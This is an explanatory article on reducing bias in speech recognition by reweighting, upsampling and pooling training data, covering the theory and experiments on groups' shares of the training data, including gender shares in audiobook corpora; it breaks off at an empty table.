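# Reweighting, upsampling and pooling training data to reduce bias in speech recognition

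## How a speech recogniser learns from a mix of speakers

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Modern recognisers are neural networks that learn from recordings, and how well they work for a given person depends partly on who was recorded. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, lists differences in error rate by dialect, accent, gender, age and speech impairment. Below, a "group" means any set of speakers for whom researchers measure the error rate separately, such as women, speakers of one dialect or people with a speech disorder.

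The groups with high error rates are often scarce in the training data, and developers have two broad responses. They can give the scarce group more weight, either by multiplying the training loss on its recordings by some factor (reweighting) or by drawing those recordings more often than their share of the data would dictate (upsampling). Or they can train one model on all available data in its natural proportions, with no weights by group (pooling), in the hope that speakers have enough in common for the model to apply what it learns from one group to another.

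### Training, pre-training and fine-tuning

In supervised training, a speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts. The network takes in each recording as a series of slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and outputs probabilities for the letters or word pieces in it. A loss function turns these probabilities into one number, which is higher when the network gave the correct transcript a lower probability. The training program calculates the gradient of the loss for a small batch of recordings and uses it to adjust all the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. The procedure takes no account of who is speaking, so a group of speakers affects the model only through the recordings it contributes.

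In *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, Tabrej and Deb (2025) describe three main designs for such networks, which differ in how they align sound with text. In one of them, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network outputs a symbol or a "blank" at every time step, so many different sequences spell the same transcript. The CTC loss, as given in *LegoSLM* (2025), is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all those sequences, so nobody has to mark when each word occurs.

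Most developers now train a recogniser in two phases, a long pre-training phase on broad data and then a shorter fine-tuning phase on chosen data. The broad data often have no transcripts. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600 languages, describes pre-training on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech. The program hides stretches of a recording, and the network must pick out the hidden sound from among 100 decoys taken from the same recording. The developers then add an output layer and fine-tune the whole network on transcribed speech. One version uses the CTC loss for this fine-tuning.

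Newer systems train in more phases. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists five, from pre-training the part that processes sound to reinforcement learning. Each phase has its own mix of speakers, and developers can vary the mix on purpose. *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on tens of millions of hours of speech from the web, then continuing the training on a mix with more dialectal speech. The developers report better recognition of dialects, and they could cut the fine-tuning data to a tenth without losing performance. A group's share of the training data therefore often differs between phases, and a study that changes the mix in fine-tuning leaves the much larger pre-training mix unchanged.

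### Word error rate and the gap between groups

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Li's university course slides, *Automatic Speech Recognition*, give a six-word example. The correct transcript is "pittsburgh is a city of bridge" and the recogniser returns "pitts berger is city off bridge". The output has two substitutions ("pitts" and "off"), one insertion ("berger") and one deletion ("a"), so the WER is four errors divided by six words, or 67%.

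The WER gap is the difference in WER between two groups. It comes in an absolute form, in percentage points, and a relative form, which divides the difference by the WER of a reference group, here the group with fewer errors. Lin and colleagues find both in use. The two can move in opposite directions, and neither is a safe guide to whether anyone is better off:

| | WER of A | WER of B | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Worst-group error |
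|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 100% | 10% |
| A gets worse | 7% | 10% | 3 points | 43% | 10% |
| Both improve | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 150% | 5% |

If group A's error rate rises from 5% to 7% while B's stays at 10%, the relative gap falls from 100% to 43%, but neither group benefits. The relative gap can also grow when both groups' errors fall by half or more. Philosophers call equality reached by making people worse off "levelling down". *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has drifted into levelling down by treating equality between groups as the whole of fairness, and that this causes avoidable harm. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that a narrow gap doesn't show a speech system is fair if it serves every group badly.

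Worst-group error, the WER of the group served worst, is less likely to mislead, since it improves only if that group's WER improves. But it doesn't reflect the damage done to A in the middle row. A study that reports only the gap or only the worst-group error therefore omits information readers need. They can calculate the other measures if the study gives each group's WER before and after the intervention.

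### Why a group with 1% of the data has about 1% of the influence

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training examples. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With N recordings and a model whose parameters are θ, the objective is

L(θ) = (1/N) × (loss on recording 1 + loss on recording 2 + … + loss on recording N)

Sort the recordings into two groups and the same average becomes

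L(θ) = f(A) × L(A, θ) + f(B) × L(B, θ)

where f(A) is A's share of the recordings and L(A, θ) is the average loss on them. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, start from this form. The shares appear in it as multipliers, although in most cases nobody picked them for that purpose. They reflect whose speech was easy to collect.

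If B supplies 1% of the recordings, f(B) is 0.01, and the overall gradient weights A's average gradient 99 times as heavily as B's. A parameter change that lowers A's average loss by 0.02 and raises B's by 1 still lowers the overall average loss, by 0.99 × 0.02 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.0098. ERM therefore favours this change, and any other that raises B's average loss by less than 99 times as much as it lowers A's.

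The figure of 1% is a rule of thumb. It assumes that both groups have gradients of about the same size, but a badly served group has higher losses, so each of its recordings may well have a larger effect on the model. B's influence on training also differs from how much it benefits, because when a change helps both groups, B gains from A's 99% as well as from its own 1%. Pooling depends on such changes being common.

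Reweighting puts a factor w in front of each group's term:

L(θ) = w(A) × f(A) × L(A, θ) + w(B) × f(B) × L(B, θ)

The weight that gives a group a desired share of the objective is that share divided by the group's natural share. For an even split between A and B, B's weight is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 and A's is 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.51. The developer usually fixes these weights in advance, but some methods, such as group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), keep raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

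### Reweighting against upsampling

Upsampling has the same objective as reweighting. With reweighting, a random draw is a B recording with probability 0.01 and its loss is multiplied by 50, so the expected contribution of B recordings is 0.5. With upsampling, the draw is a B recording with probability 0.5 and its loss counts once, which also gives 0.5. An and colleagues note that the expected gradients are equal for any parameter values. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that the two losses are identical for any number of groups if every step uses the entire dataset.

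Large models don't train that way. Each step uses a small batch, which makes the methods behave differently. Suppose a batch holds 32 recordings and B makes up 1% of the pool. Under reweighting, nearly three batches in four contain no B recording, and when one does appear, its weight of 50 shifts the parameters sharply in its direction. In An and colleagues' formula, a group's contribution to the average squared gradient is proportional to a²/f under reweighting and to a under resampling (their term for changing how often a group appears in the sample), where a is the group's desired share and f its natural share. For B these values are 25 and 0.5, so updates are far noisier under reweighting.

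The noise's effect on the finished model is less clear. An and colleagues built a toy problem with one good solution and one inferior one. A group that should have made up 60% of the data made up only 10%. Training with reweighting started next to the good solution but jumped to the inferior one within a few steps, while training with resampling stayed near the good one. Their stability test requires a certain quantity to be no greater than 1. At the step size they used, it was 1.30 for reweighting and 0.55 for resampling.

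Li and colleagues got a milder result from real models, though these models translated text. One of their tests combined 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs with 600,000 English–Romanian ones, so Romanian had about 1% of the data. The variance in gradient size from batch to batch was 2.25 with reweighting and 0.62 with upsampling, and the model learned Romanian faster with upsampling. Given enough steps, however, both methods reached the same loss on held-out text, so in that setting the noise only slowed training. The toy problem shows that noise can do more harm than this, but it was designed to contain a trap, and neither paper tested speech.

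Upsampling can cause overfitting because it repeats the same recordings. If ten hours of speech are drawn fifty times, a large network can memorise those recordings without getting better at the group's speech in general. Li and colleagues saw this when they upsampled Romanian heavily alongside French: the model was already overfitting on Romanian while it still had room to improve on French. Their remedy is to upsample heavily at the start and return to natural proportions later. Compared with using natural proportions throughout, this raised scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 3.1 points for the scarcest languages in a set of eight and lowered them by 0.2 points for the most plentiful.

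### The range between pooling and a balanced mix

Developers seldom have to choose between natural proportions and exactly equal shares. A common rule makes each group's share of the draws proportional to its hours of speech raised to a power b:

share of group g = hours(g)^b / (sum of hours^b over all groups)

With b = 1, each group keeps its natural share, which is pooling. With b = 0, every group gets the same share, which is a balanced mix. Values in between raise the shares of scarce groups without making all the shares equal. Some papers use a "temperature" instead of b, where b is 1 divided by the temperature.

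Suppose a developer has 990 hours of A and 10 hours of B, and will train on 1,000 hours' worth of draws:

| b | B's share | Hours of B drawn | Uses of each B recording | Uses of each A recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 1% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 91 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 201 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0 (balanced mix) | 50% | 500 | 50 | 0.5 |

Because the budget here equals the hours of data available, the number of uses is also the loss weight that reweighting would need for the same effect. The square root (b = 0.5) multiplies B's share of the draws by nine and reduces A's draws by less than a tenth. Setting b = 0 means fifty passes over B's ten hours, while about half of A's recordings go unused. Longer training increases the repetition, to 500 passes with a budget of 10,000 hours.

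That is roughly what happened in text models. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) calculated in *UniMax* that a popular setting, equivalent to b = 0.3, repeated the smallest of about a hundred languages more than 100 times over a trillion tokens of training. When they trained three models with heavy upsampling, the smallest did not overfit on the scarcest language, the middle one overfitted slightly and the largest overfitted clearly. Their alternative divides the training budget evenly among languages but caps the number of passes over any one of them. In the example above, a cap of ten passes would give B 100 hours of draws, or 10%, and A the other 900.

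Speech recognition developers use the same rule, mostly to balance languages. *Whisfusion* (2025), a recogniser trained on 11 languages, uses b = 0.3, which reduces English from 74.8% of the hours to 23.2% of the draws. The most informative test is in *Omnilingual ASR*, where the developers trained the same model with seven combinations of two exponents, one for languages and one for source corpora. They measured character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. On languages with under 10 hours of training data, the average error was 26.4% with natural proportions and 21.1% with equal shares. On languages with more than 50 hours, it also fell, from 6.8% to 6.3%.

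Equal shares did best on that count, but the developers decided against them. Much of the gain came from one corpus that spans over a thousand languages but has a narrow range of recording conditions. Giving scarce languages more weight also gives more weight to whatever else their recordings have in common, including the microphone and the room. Equal shares gave higher errors on two collections of noisier and more varied speech than the compromise the developers settled on (0.5 for corpora, 0.25 for languages). On a corpus of eight languages with plenty of data, the error was 3.9% with equal shares and 3.2% with natural proportions.

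### Three decisions that look alike

"Increased proportions of dialectal speech", the phrase in *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report*, could describe any of three quite different decisions. A developer can change the weight of recordings already in hand, by reweighting or upsampling. Someone planning a dataset can change its allocation, meaning how a training set of fixed size is divided among groups. Or the developer can go out and add new recordings to the ones already there. Starting again from 990 hours of A and 10 of B:

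| | Different hours of A | Different hours of B | Size of the set | B's share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Change the weight (b = 0) | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Change the allocation | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Add 490 hours of B | 990 | 500 | 1,490 | 34% |

Changing the weight takes little effort, but it adds no new voices. If twenty people recorded B's ten hours, the model still learns B's speech from those twenty people. A crude way to balance the groups without repeating anything is to discard recordings of A until both groups have the same number of hours. Here that would leave 20 hours out of 1,000, and Lin and colleagues warn that this downsampling throws away useful examples and can lower overall accuracy.

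A new allocation adds 490 hours of fresh speech from B and removes 490 hours of A's. This suits a team that can afford to record 1,000 hours and must decide whom to record. Because both groups' data change at once, a fall in B's error shows that B's own speech helped B more than the A speech it replaced, but not that A's speech was useless to B.

Adding recordings of B leaves A's data unchanged, so it is the cleanest way to measure transfer, the change in one group's error caused by another group's data. Transfer is positive if A's error falls after B's 490 hours are added, and negative if it rises. A change in B's error is harder to interpret because B's share and the total amount of data have both grown. An improvement might come from the additional recordings of B in particular or from having more speech of any kind. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to train another model with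 490 extra hours of A instead and compare the two.

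## What theory predicts about weights and shared data

Pooling helps a scarce group only if it gains from other people's recordings. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for the size of that gain. It splits a group's loss into three parts:

loss of group g ≈ s / (n_g)^p + t / n^q + floor

Here n_g is the amount of training data from group g, and n is the amount from all groups. The own-data term, s / (n_g)^p, shrinks only when group g's data grow, while the shared term, t / n^q, shrinks when any group's data grow. More data doesn't lower the floor, which can exist, for instance, because some recordings are too noisy for anyone to transcribe. The constants and the floor can differ between groups but can't be negative.

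If a developer trains a separate model for each group, t is zero, since no model receives another group's data. If group membership makes no difference to the task, s is zero. Rolf and colleagues also analyze an intermediate case, a linear model in which two groups share every coefficient except the intercept. Part of the expected error then shrinks as 1/n_g, because a group's intercept can be estimated only from its own data, and part shrinks roughly as 1/n. An accent that changes only a few vowels is a loose equivalent in speech.

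The formula is an assumption for neural networks. It applies only once each group has some minimum number of examples, and it gives all groups the same exponents p and q. It also treats an hour from a closely related dialect the same as an hour from a distant one.

### An invented example

Take the 990 hours of A and 10 hours of B again, and suppose that both exponents are 0.5, both constants are 1 and the floor is zero. These numbers are invented. B's own-data term is 1/√10, or 0.316, while A's is only 0.0318. Both groups have the same shared term, 1/√1000, or 0.0316. The developer can now afford 90 more hours of speech:

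| | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0634 | 0.3479 |
| Add 90 hours of B | 0.0621 | 0.1303 |
| Add 90 hours of A | 0.0607 | 0.3465 |

Giving the hours to B cuts its own-data term from 0.316 to 0.100. It also cuts A's shared term from 0.0316 to 0.0303, so A gains a little from B's speech. Giving the hours to A instead helps A about twice as much, because both of its terms fall, but lowers B's loss by less than half a percent. An unlimited supply of A's speech would remove B's shared term but still leave B's loss at 0.316.

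Pooling is enough when the own-data term is small, either because the group already has plenty of data or because its speech differs little from everyone else's. If s were 0.01 for both groups instead of 1, B would start at 0.0348 and A at 0.0319, a small gap given that B has only 1% of the data. When the own-data term dominates, B needs more training data from its own speakers.

Data bought for B help A most when the whole training set is small. In the table, the 90 hours bought for B lower A's loss by 2%. If the developer had started with 90 hours of A and 10 of B, the same purchase would have lowered it by 13%.

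Even a developer who cares only about average loss should over-represent B. Rolf and colleagues show that the best share for a group is proportional to (its share of the population × s)^(1/(p+1)). If s is the same for every group and p = 0.5, a group that makes up 1% of users should supply about 4.5% of the recordings. In the example, if 99% of users belong to A, buying B's speech still gives a lower average loss (0.0628) than buying A's (0.0636).

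### How well the formula fits

Rolf and colleagues tested the formula on five non-speech datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online-course records and census data. They trained models on 124 combinations of group sizes, ten times each. The fitted curves followed the overall trends only after the researchers let the exponents differ between groups.

The balance between the terms varied a lot across datasets. For the photographs, the shared term nearly vanished, so each group depended on its own data, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.54. For book reviews, both terms mattered. Transfer can evidently be one-sided, since in the skin-lesion data, images of younger patients barely improved results for older patients, while younger patients did benefit from the larger total.

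The individual constants are much less trustworthy than the curves. In one trial, Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose how to allocate a new set of 40,000. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for history books ranged from 0.002% to 82%. The formula is good for reasoning about which term dominates, but someone planning a speech collection shouldn't expect a precise quota from a small pilot.

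The model also can't represent negative transfer. Each term falls or stays constant as data grow, so extra recordings of A never harm B. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in their own skin-lesion data, discussed below.

Loss weights don't appear in the formula either, because n_g counts different recordings, not repeats. Rolf and colleagues analyze weights separately and prove that weights and allocation can partly substitute for each other. For a fixed objective, the estimate of the loss is least noisy when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the spread of its losses. If all groups have the same spread, it is best to record them in the desired proportions and leave them unweighted. In their experiments, balanced sampling and group DRO helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training set. Reweighting barely changed the results on course and census data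 and raised the loss on book reviews.

### Why weights can stop mattering in large networks

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) raises a more serious doubt about weights ("importance weighting" is another name for reweighting). A small model, such as a straight line fitted to points from a curve, has to make errors somewhere, and weights determine where. A large network may be able to fit every training example. Once it does, it no longer has to accept errors on some training examples to reduce errors on others, so there is no trade-off for the weights to determine.

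Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect was gone. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, slightly more than the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases behaved the same way, but with extreme weights it took over 100 passes to settle. Developers normally fine-tune such a model for three or four passes.

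Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, which is easiest to see in a linear classifier. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, continued training moves it towards the position with the widest gap on either side. Only the nearest points determine that position. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving a point a whole-number weight is like repeating it, and extra copies in the same place don't move the boundary.

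The arithmetic of the loss leads to the same conclusion. For an example that the classifier gets right by a margin m, the usual loss is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 50, or 3.9, from the margin. As training continues, the margins grow without limit, so subtracting 3.9 matters less and less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls as a power of the margin, so that a weight rescales the margin and its effect persists. On images, their loss raised test accuracy by as much as 9% over reweighted training with the usual loss.

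Upsampling by repetition has the same weakness as reweighting because it only adds copies. Discarding recordings of the larger group removes data points, and Byrd and Lipton found that this did change the network's predictions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models across data sources, cites an earlier finding of the same pattern for groups. However, discarding recordings this way loses most of the larger group's speech.

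### Regularisation and early stopping

The main remedy is to prevent the network from fitting its training data perfectly. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this with either a strong L2 penalty, which increases the loss when parameters are large, or early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete. Their work is closer to the speech problem than Byrd and Lipton's because it concerns groups within a task rather than classes of answer.

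The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on every group in the training set but only 60.0% on the worst group in the test set. Even group DRO has little left to correct here because all the training losses are near zero.

A strong penalty without weights made things worse, and accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%. The network now had to make errors somewhere, and minimising the average put them on the smallest group. Weights have a job to do again in this setting. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with upsampling to equal group shares, using the best penalty and stopping time they found for each:

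| Accuracy on the worst group | Ordinary training (ERM) | Balanced mix by upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | 47.8% | 83.3% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 66.4% | 64.8% |

The gains on images came with a drop of about two points in average accuracy. On MultiNLI, upsampling lowered both average and worst-group accuracy, apparently because it gave too much weight to the rare group and too little to the others.

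In Byrd and Lipton's earlier experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of weights, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. They were uneasy about this remedy because it makes a weight's influence depend on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and they saw no principled way to choose that strength. In a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), an L2 penalty restored some influence when the classes were of equal size, but none when they were unequal.

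Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, analyse a simplified network that can fit its data perfectly. Weights change the order in which the network learns, but not the solution it finally reaches. Without them, if common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to tell the rare classes apart as the common ones. In a test on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others, the unweighted network separated the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all the distinctions by about step 70. Weights would therefore look very effective at step 100, but may seem to do nothing if training runs to the end.

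Between the small model and the perfect fit there is a middle range, which Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, examine for a network whose final layer alone is retrained. Weights still work there, but the textbook weight is too small. Let r be the ratio of common to rare examples, f the rare class's share and k the number of inputs to the final layer divided by the number of examples. The weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

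r + (r − 1) × k / (2f − k)

Suppose the smaller class makes up a fraction f = 0.2 of the training data and the final layer has k = 0.2 inputs per training example. The textbook weight for the smaller class is then 4, but equalising the two classes' errors takes a weight of 7. If k reaches 2f, no finite weight equalises them, so a class with 1% of the data needs a training set with more than 50 examples for every input to the final layer. The proof assumes two classes with bell-shaped data and a squared loss, so these numbers don't carry over to a speech recogniser. But a recogniser may well also need a larger weight when data is scarcer relative to the size of the model.

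### Are speech recognisers in this regime?

Large-scale pre-training probably does not make a model fit its training data perfectly. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, reports between two and three passes over the training data. The developers did not consider overfitting a large concern and added regularisation only to a later version, which they trained for 2.5 times as many passes. After two or three passes over a huge and varied collection, a model still makes many errors on the training data, and weights can still influence which speakers those errors affect.

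Fine-tuning on little data comes closer to the conditions that worried Byrd and Lipton. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) describes adapting Whisper to an Amazonian language with 32 minutes of speech. The loss kept falling after the WER had levelled off at 37.5%. But developers usually stop early in such cases, for reasons unrelated to weights. In *BaltiVoice* (2026), on the Balti language, WER fell from 28.3% to 24.8% by step 1,750 of 3,000 and then fluctuated, so the developers kept the model from that step. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) follows a similar rule for 50 languages with about 98 minutes of speech each. One of its models did best after seven of ten passes through the data.

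Weights can therefore still have some effect under standard practice, but the stopping point matters. Sagawa and colleagues stopped at the pass with the best accuracy for the worst group, while a developer who watches the average WER will tend to stop when the model works best for the majority.

A recogniser can also be in both regimes at once. If it has memorised B's upsampled recordings but is still far from fitting A's, B's training loss is close to zero, so increasing B's weight has little effect.

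### A minority that stops using the system

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed training set, but commercial systems often learn from the people who use them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) argues that training to minimise average loss can then drive minority users away. Its opening example is a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Some speakers with those accents stop using it, so the next version has less of their speech to learn from. It then makes more errors on their speech, and more of them leave.

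In their model, each group's expected number of users changes from one round to the next as follows:

users next round = users now × retention(loss) + new arrivals

A group's retention falls as its loss rises, and each round the developer trains a new model only on data from current users. Even two groups of equal size with equal errors may not stay equal. Suppose one group needs the answer −1 and the other needs +1, the system can give only one answer, and each group's loss is the squared distance between that answer and the one it needs. With equal groups, the best answer is 0, and both have a loss of 1. If chance raises the second group to 60% of users, the best answer moves to 0.2, and the loss becomes 0.64 for the larger group and 1.44 for the smaller one. If retention is e^(−loss), the larger group keeps 53% of its users and the smaller one keeps 24%.

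New arrivals move the groups back towards equality, so the outcome depends on whether this effect is stronger than the one driving them apart. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for equality to collapse, which is that a shift in the mix changes the groups' losses more sharply than the flow of users can offset. In this example, the two sides of the condition are 4 and about 3.4, so any small disturbance grows until one group dominates.

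They also simulated two groups that a single decision rule could have served well. Each group started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round. In most runs, training to minimise average loss began to produce very poor results for one group after about 300 rounds, because the best rule for one group was no better than chance for the other. A version of distributionally robust optimisation that needs no group labels kept accuracy at about 80%.

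There is less evidence from people. Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, then had 1,000 online workers retype tweets with them and say whether they would keep using the system. Robust training raised retention for the African-American English tweets from 0.7 to 0.85. But the researchers assigned the tweets to workers who were not necessarily speakers of the dialect, and they used the survey answers to simulate how users would leave over time. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) gives speech recognition software as an example of something people abandon when it makes too many errors. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) also simulates departures, over 30 rounds of training.

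The spiral could happen to a recogniser retrained on its users' speech, but only if people leave because of errors and the developer doesn't replace their speech from elsewhere. Keeping old recordings would slow the spiral, since in the model a departing user's data vanish. Positive transfer would also slow it. The collapse in the examples occurs because the groups' needs conflict, so serving one better means serving the other worse.

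### When more data hurts a group

Conflict of that kind is also one cause of negative transfer, which Rolf and colleagues' formula leaves out. The simplest cause is limited capacity. If a straight line has to fit a curve, extra points at one end pull it away from the curve at the other. A small recogniser, such as one built for a phone, may similarly have too few parameters for every accent. Doubling A's 990 hours halves B's share of the objective to 0.5%, which may lower accuracy on B while raising it on A. Reweighting or a larger network can reverse this, but a larger network also fits B's few recordings more easily, which makes the weights less effective.

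Conflicting labels are harder to fix. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like an American's "pin", so the same sound has to be transcribed as different words. A network can resolve the conflict if it has enough capacity and the rest of the recording reveals the accent. Otherwise, changing the weights only changes which group gets the wrong word. Models can also learn unwanted transcription habits. Some of Whisper's training transcripts named the speakers, and the model learned to add speakers' names, which were almost always wrong. Whisper's developers removed the habit by fine-tuning briefly on transcripts without such names.

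In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, a study outside speech recognition, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 patients from each of 12 American hospitals and then added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another one. For one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "other". For another hospital, some minority patients fared worse even when the extra data came from that same hospital.

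Two obvious criteria for choosing data, the subgroup's share of the training set and the similarity between the two hospitals' patients, had no statistically significant link with the change in accuracy. Accuracy did track the difference between the rate of positive outcomes that the model predicted for a subgroup and the true rate. Tan and colleagues suspect that mixing patients with different outcome rates causes part of the harm. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a model that predicts the wrong rate must be making errors. With only 400 test patients per hospital, results for the smallest subgroups may also be noisy. Speech has no direct counterpart to an outcome rate, but the study is a good reason to measure transfer instead of inferring it from similarity.

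The remaining cause is source-specific cues, which Rolf and colleagues' counterexample illustrates. Of the 16,965 skin images in their full training set, 7,401 came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out raised AUROC on all the other images from 0.890 to 0.905 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Many of the study's images contain coloured dots, so a network can learn that dots mean "benign", which is useless for images from other sources. The difference in the proportion of malignant lesions between this study and the other sources may also explain part of the result.

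In speech, the equivalent cue might be a microphone, a studio or a style of reading. Fine-tuning on Romanian news in *RO-N3WS* (2026) improved recognition of news but raised the WER on stories from 10.9% to 14.0%. A small amount of speech from the same source as the test recordings can also help a lot. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* describes retraining MMS, a multilingual recogniser that had learned mostly from readings of religious texts. About 98 minutes per language from the same collections as the test recordings improved its recognition more than all its original transcribed speech in those languages had. When a group's recordings all come from one source, researchers can easily mistake the effect of the source for the effect of the group.

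## Experiments that change who is in the training set but not its size

Women speak less than men in French broadcast archives, and speech recognisers trained on those archives make more errors on women's speech. In *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) trained a recogniser on 100 hours of radio and television in which women had 23% of the speaking time. On other programmes, the average WER was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men. But the shortage of women's speech may not be the only cause, because the gap was significant only among occasional speakers, not among people who spoke often and at length, such as presenters.

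A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of a group's share of the training data by replacing, for example, recordings of men with recordings of women, or the reverse, while keeping the total number of recordings and the training procedure the same. If a group's share matters much, its WER should fall steadily as the share grows.

### Women's share of an audiobook corpus

Two years later, the same researchers ran such an experiment in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2021). They used LibriSpeech, a corpus of about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks, to build three training sets of 3,816 "books" each, where a book is one reader's recording of a chapter. Women read 30% of the books in one set, 50% in another and 70% in the third. The sets overlapped as much as possible, so the women in the 30% set also appeared in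 the other two. The test set contained 87 books read by 40 other people.

| Women's share of the books | WER of women | WER of men | Overall WER | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 9.7% | 2.6 points |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 10.2% | 1.9 points |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 1.3 points |

The overall WERs don't differ significantly. The gap between women and men narrows as women's share grows, and is statistically significant only in the 30% set. Between 30% and 50%, however, the gap narrows because men's WER rises, while women's doesn't improve. Between 50% and 70%, men's WER falls even though they have 763 fewer books in the training set.

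Garnerin and colleagues then built two additional gender-balanced sets, again with 3,816 books, but chose the readers at random each time. The WERs were 9.31% and 7.65%, a significant difference and larger than the 1.2 points between the best and worst of the three gender ratios. Women's WER was 10.2% with one set of readers and 8.3% with the other, while men's was 8.1% and 6.8%. Including the original balanced set, overall WER varied by about 2.5 points across three training sets with identical gender shares.

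The random starting point of training might have caused some of that spread. The researchers trained three times on a single balanced set with different starting points and found no significant difference. They concluded that the results depend more on which individuals are in the training set, and how close their voices are to those in the test set, than on how many of them are women. The amount of data mattered more than either. The same kind of model trained on all 5,466 books reached a WER of 4.2%.

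### What men's recordings add for women, and the reverse

Garnerin and colleagues also trained one model on women only and another on men only, with 2,671 books each. They did not compare these models with the mixed ones book for book, but the way they built the sets makes this possible. LibriSpeech has exactly 2,671 books read by women, so the women-only set and the 70% set both contain all of them, and the 70% set adds 1,145 books read by men.

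| Training set | WER of women | WER of men |
|---|---|---|
| 2,671 women's books | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| 2,671 women's and 1,145 men's | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| 2,671 men's books | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| 2,671 men's and 1,145 women's | 10.9% | 8.3% |

Adding the men's books lowered men's WER by 4.4 points and women's by 1.3. The pattern is the same the other way round. With 1,145 women's books added to 2,671 men's, women's WER fell by 3.8 points and men's by 0.8. (The two sets of men's books may not be identical, but the corpus has only 2,795 of them, so at least 95% must be shared.)

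Both groups therefore did better when the other group's recordings were added to their own. This is weak evidence of positive transfer. Women's WER differed by 1.9 points between the two extra balanced sets, so a gain of 1.3 points is within the variation from choosing different readers. The improvements of about 4 points for the missing group are harder to explain this way.

Most of the benefit of including women in this corpus seems to come from the first thousand or so books. In the table, women's WER was 14.7% with no women in the training set and 10.9% with 1,145 women's books. It was also 10.9% when the model was trained on all 2,671 women's books and no men. Rolf and colleagues' own-data term similarly falls steeply at first and then levels off.

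### Is there a best ratio?

In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) varied women's share of the training data in finer steps, from 0% to 100% in ten-point increments. They fine-tuned the small version of Whisper on eleven sets of 2,671 LibriSpeech recordings each and tested each model on the corpus's harder test set, which has 17 women and 16 men.

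| Women's share | WER of women | WER of men | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|---|
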